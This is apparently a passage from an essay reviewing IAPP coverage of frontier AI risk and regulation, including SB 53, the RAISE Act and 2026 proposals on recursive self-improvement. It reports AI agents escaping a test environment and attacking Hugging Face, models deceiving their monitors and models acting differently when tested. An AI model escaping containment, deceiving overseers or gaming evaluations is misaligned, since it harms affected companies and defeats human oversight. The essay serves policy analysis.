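The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach with the developers of the most capable models. According to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), by the Commission's digital policy department, DG CNECT, developers have to state in writing who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. They also have to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk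 culture. The approach borrows from other safety-critical industries, which is a reason to take it seriously but doesn't prove that the same measures will work for AI.

Good records could even help with Ravindra's problem. If a company's records show that its reviewers haven't overruled the software once in six months, the company has a reason to test whether they are checking its recommendations. It could slip deliberately wrong recommendations into their work and see how many they catch.

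## How they treat frontier models and catastrophic risk

The IAPP's AI news includes articles on frontier risk, several of them from autumn 2026, but a common complaint is that it gives catastrophic risk little attention. The fifteen headlines counted earlier seem to support this, since none was about the subject, but they covered only two weeks. Searching for articles on frontier risk finds some but doesn't measure their share of the news, because the search leaves out everything else the IAPP published.

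The answer also depends on whether "little attention" means that the subject rarely comes up, that it appears only in passing, or that the articles describe the danger only vaguely.

### From the 2023 pause letter to SB 53

The IAPP reported on these fears before it had an AI newsletter. In April 2023, a column in its Asia-Pacific digest covered an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for a pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. The columnist found the letter "rather sobering" and quoted its warning about digital minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The columnist then discussed privacy breaches, ethics frameworks and payment for people whose work helps train AI.

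The next month, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined leading AI scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). No IAPP article about the statement seems to be publicly available. This is only weak evidence that the IAPP neglected it, because the Daily Dashboard could have linked to another outlet's story without leaving a public record.

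A clearer case of thin coverage came that November, when the EU and 28 countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration at the UK's AI Safety Summit. The IAPP's *AI safety agreement draws global support* is a single paragraph that quotes the declaration on managing "potential risks" but gives no example of one, although the declaration warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models.

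California's bills got fuller treatment. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to screen and audit their models for risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue if a company's AI caused mass harm. Duball opened the IAPP's *Last-minute legislative decisions shape California's AI, privacy regimes* with the veto and gave it about half the article. The rest covered other bills, mostly on privacy. He quoted both Newsom and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, who said voluntary commitments from industry "rarely work out well for the public".

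It is doubtful that Anthropic ultimately argued, as Duball wrote in that article, that the bill's core objectives would cut into innovation. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed the company among the bill's cautious supporters, and the Anthropic co-founder whom Duball quoted had called the bill "a promising first step".

A narrower bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025, and staff writer Caitlin Andrews explained it in the IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*. Frontier developers with annual revenues of at least $500 million must publish a framework for making their models safe, and violators face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The law also creates a way to report critical incidents to the state. These include loss of control and models that deceive the people monitoring them, which Andrews covered in only one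 sentence. She spent longer on penalties, whistleblowers and lawsuits. Usefully for the IAPP's readers, one lawyer told her that consumers might use a company's own safety disclosures as evidence against it.

New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act. Like California's SB 53, it requires published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. New York amended the act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. *The new frontier*, written for the IAPP by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, compares the two laws after that amendment. Two differences remained: California's law protects whistleblowers at AI developers, and New York's gives companies less time to report an incident. The article mentions catastrophic risk in its opening lines, but most of it is for members only.

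A discussion of AI transparency could still easily leave out frontier risk in 2025. Around September, Zweifel-Keegan wrote a column on what lawmakers mean by the term. He discussed telling consumers that they are dealing with a machine, explaining automated decisions and disclosing the use of personal data. He didn't discuss what developers should disclose about dangerous models, although SB 53 was then close to becoming law.

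### September 2026: the calls to slow down

By September 2026, the subject was much harder to leave out. In July, AI agents developed by OpenAI had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction.

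LaCasse reported on 10 September, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. The rest of his article was mostly about what politicians might do. He covered a planned Senate investigation of the Hugging Face attack and two new California laws on independent safety assessments and AI auditors, and noted that neither law required the "kill switch" included in SB 1047.

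Four days later, White reported on Amodei's essay urging AI companies to slow down. Amodei said he had been persuaded by the Hugging Face attack and by recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. He thought that delaying critical capabilities by even a year or two would give researchers more time to work on alignment. His plan would place independent evaluators inside AI companies and have developers cooperate more closely. Democratic countries would coordinate their safety standards and later seek international agreements.

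White reported that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, though DeepMind's Demis Hassabis thought parts of it needed another look. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent evaluators but wanted companies to spread the benefits of AI faster. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused US organisations of "fearmongering". White also reported that Anthropic, although it was calling for more outside scrutiny, had decided not to submit its latest Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing.

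The article is mainly about who supported the plan and whether rival governments could agree on it. White quoted Amodei on how developers would use the extra time, but the others she quoted on industry and geopolitics were nearly all executives and officials, and Coxon was the only researcher. Nobody in those parts of the article assessed whether a year or two would be enough, or how an outsider could tell that a company had slowed down.

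White's next report, *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*, came three days later and covered a Politico conference where David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the idea of imminent human extinction a "hoax". Representative Greg Casar wanted to pause "the most dangerous kind of research and development" and create a federal oversight agency. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that would handle any bill, said it was naive to expect China to follow if the United States limited itself.

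White also quoted Anthropic's Sarah Heck, who said businesses benefit from knowing the rules, and Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, who objected to the idea that nobody is responsible when an agent carries out an attack. Delangue's point is the most useful one in the article for a compliance officer, who may have to work out whether the user, the developer or a supplier is responsible for an agent's actions. The article gives a fair picture of the disagreement but doesn't show whether Sacks or Casar had the better evidence.

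### December 2026: should rules cover the model or the pace?

The two December columns followed new essays by Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Casovan used the essays to ask who should shape AI. She quoted both men on human choice and control, and devoted most of her column to people and institutions outside the frontier companies. She also wrote that catastrophic risk remains the main topic in the United States, particularly on the coasts, while other regions tend to put more emphasis on risks from systems already in use.

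Zweifel-Keegan asked what the law should regulate. He described two waves of proposals, which the table sets out.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | A particular model | The speed of development, especially where AI helps build its successors |
| Typical measures | Thresholds for computing power, tests before release, safety frameworks and incident reports | Reports on automated research, checks during training and internal use, and limits on pace |
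| Examples | SB 53, the RAISE Act and the top tier of the EU's general-purpose AI rules | The RSI Safety Act, a bill in the US House, and Amodei's second essay |

Zweifel-Keegan gave two reasons for the change. The computing power used to train a model is no longer a reliable guide to what it can do, so a law based on that figure may cover the wrong models. A developer can also use a powerful model internally to speed up its research before any check tied to public release applies. Amodei therefore proposed in his second essay that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors.

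The RSI Safety Act would take a lighter approach, requiring quarterly reports to a new Commerce Department office on how far a company had automated its research and how much humans oversaw it. In November, a group of experts convened by Newsom recommended similar reports for California, including the share of computing power used for automated research. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the group's report was the first government report to show how the two kinds of rules could fit together.

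He also pointed out that recursive self-improvement remains "a loosely defined concept", which is a serious problem for a law. Engineers at AI companies already use models to help build new ones, so a rule that applies above some level of automation must include a way to measure that level.

### How often and how prominently

The three September reports appeared within eight days, and the two December columns within three. The coverage seems to come in bursts after an attack, a resignation or an essay by a chief executive, with quieter periods between them, such as late November. No public data show its share over a whole year.

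Coverage of frontier models and catastrophic risk was fairly prominent when it appeared. The 2026 articles are full-length, and two of the IAPP's managing directors wrote the December columns. Links to both of White's reports also circulate with email-tracking codes, a sign that the IAPP sent each report out in more than one email. Where the reports appeared in those emails isn't public.

The detailed analysis of SB 53 and the RAISE Act was for members only, so other readers got much more political argument than practical detail.

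### Technical evidence and legal consequences

The articles cover government and company proposals in much more detail than the evidence for the danger. Zweifel-Keegan came closest to explaining the danger when he quoted METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR found that public evidence was "insufficient to rule out" a drastic acceleration of AI research within the next couple of years, meaning progress too fast for people to understand the risks of new systems and react to them.

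That conclusion is alarming, but being unable to rule something out is different from expecting it. The column leaves out what METR measured, which a reader would need to know to judge how worried to be. It also omits how often the chatbots in the US government's tests produced feasible attack plans, and whether those plans went beyond what an attacker could find online.

White used "AI alignment" without defining it and linked the words to a newspaper article. In *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, Dempsey mentioned one estimate that frontier companies' products had misbehaved in tens of thousands of incidents. He treated these incidents as matters of enforcement and liability, which is natural for a law lecturer who runs the IAPP's Cybersecurity Law Center.

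Compliance officers need to know who might sue whom, but an employer deciding whether to give an agent access to its customer database also needs to know how the OpenAI agents got out, what they were trying to achieve and what would have stopped them. The IAPP sometimes directs readers to technical help, such as the Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidelines on containing AI agents, which were on Casovan's reading list. A few sentences on how a test worked would help readers judge the proposals based on it, even though a news article can't teach them how to evaluate a model.

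### Catastrophic risk against high risk

Casovan's December column discussed how much attention catastrophic risk and high risk each deserve. It described a panel on AI assurance (ways of checking that a system works as claimed) at the IAPP's Brussels congress, which she joined with speakers from Microsoft and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The panelists distinguished catastrophic risk from high risk and agreed that both need research and mitigation, but there was also concern that fear of catastrophe "can overshadow current issues with AI adoption".

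There is a good case for this concern. A hiring program that wrongly rejects older applicants harms people now, and the employer can test it, fix it or stop using it. The law already identifies many such systems and sets deadlines for companies to comply. If a board spends its one annual discussion of AI on human extinction, it may never ask who checks the hiring program. Many more IAPP members could do something about that program than about a frontier company's training run, which few of them could affect.

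The argument also predates the column. TechTarget reported in 2023 that some people had responded to the extinction statement by saying society should deal with existing AI bias instead. Newsom used similar reasoning when he vetoed SB 1047, objecting that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

Casovan didn't give an example of an organisation that had neglected a present problem because it was worried about a catastrophe. The IAPP itself kept publishing practical advice throughout the autumn.

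One argument for giving severe risks more space is their scale. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that US bills on frontier AI typically define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Society can correct many smaller failures after they happen, but it might not recover from the worst ones. Waiting for disasters to happen is therefore a poor way to decide how much attention these risks deserve. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, pointed out that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposed the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

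These risks can also be hard to raise at work. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* cites this difficulty as a reason for publishing its single sentence on extinction. A compliance officer who brings up loss of control in a meeting may sound unserious, and regular coverage in a professional newsletter would make the subject easier to raise.

The Hugging Face attack also makes it harder to separate present risks from future ones. The agents that escaped came from a frontier developer, and the victim was another company with ordinary security concerns. An employer that buys access to frontier models has a practical reason to learn how they fail, even if it considers extinction very unlikely. This seems a stronger argument for more coverage in the IAPP's newsletters than the scale of the worst case, because readers can act on it.

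Casovan argued that the two camps have much in common. Both want people to direct the growth of AI, stay involved throughout a system's life and carry out independent audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports her point about audits, reporting that a growing number of policymakers, industry leaders and advocates want independent assessments.

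But the two kinds of audit involve different work. Someone auditing a hiring program can compare how often it rejects applicants from different groups and check the company's records against a technical standard. An evaluator inside a frontier company may need access to an unreleased model, and has to consider whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Experience auditing hiring programs doesn't automatically qualify someone to evaluate frontier models.

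Human oversight is harder to extend to frontier models. A manager can review a rejected job application before the letter goes out. But a person who had to approve every step of an automated research system would either limit it to a human pace, slowing development much as Amodei wants, or start approving steps without understanding them.
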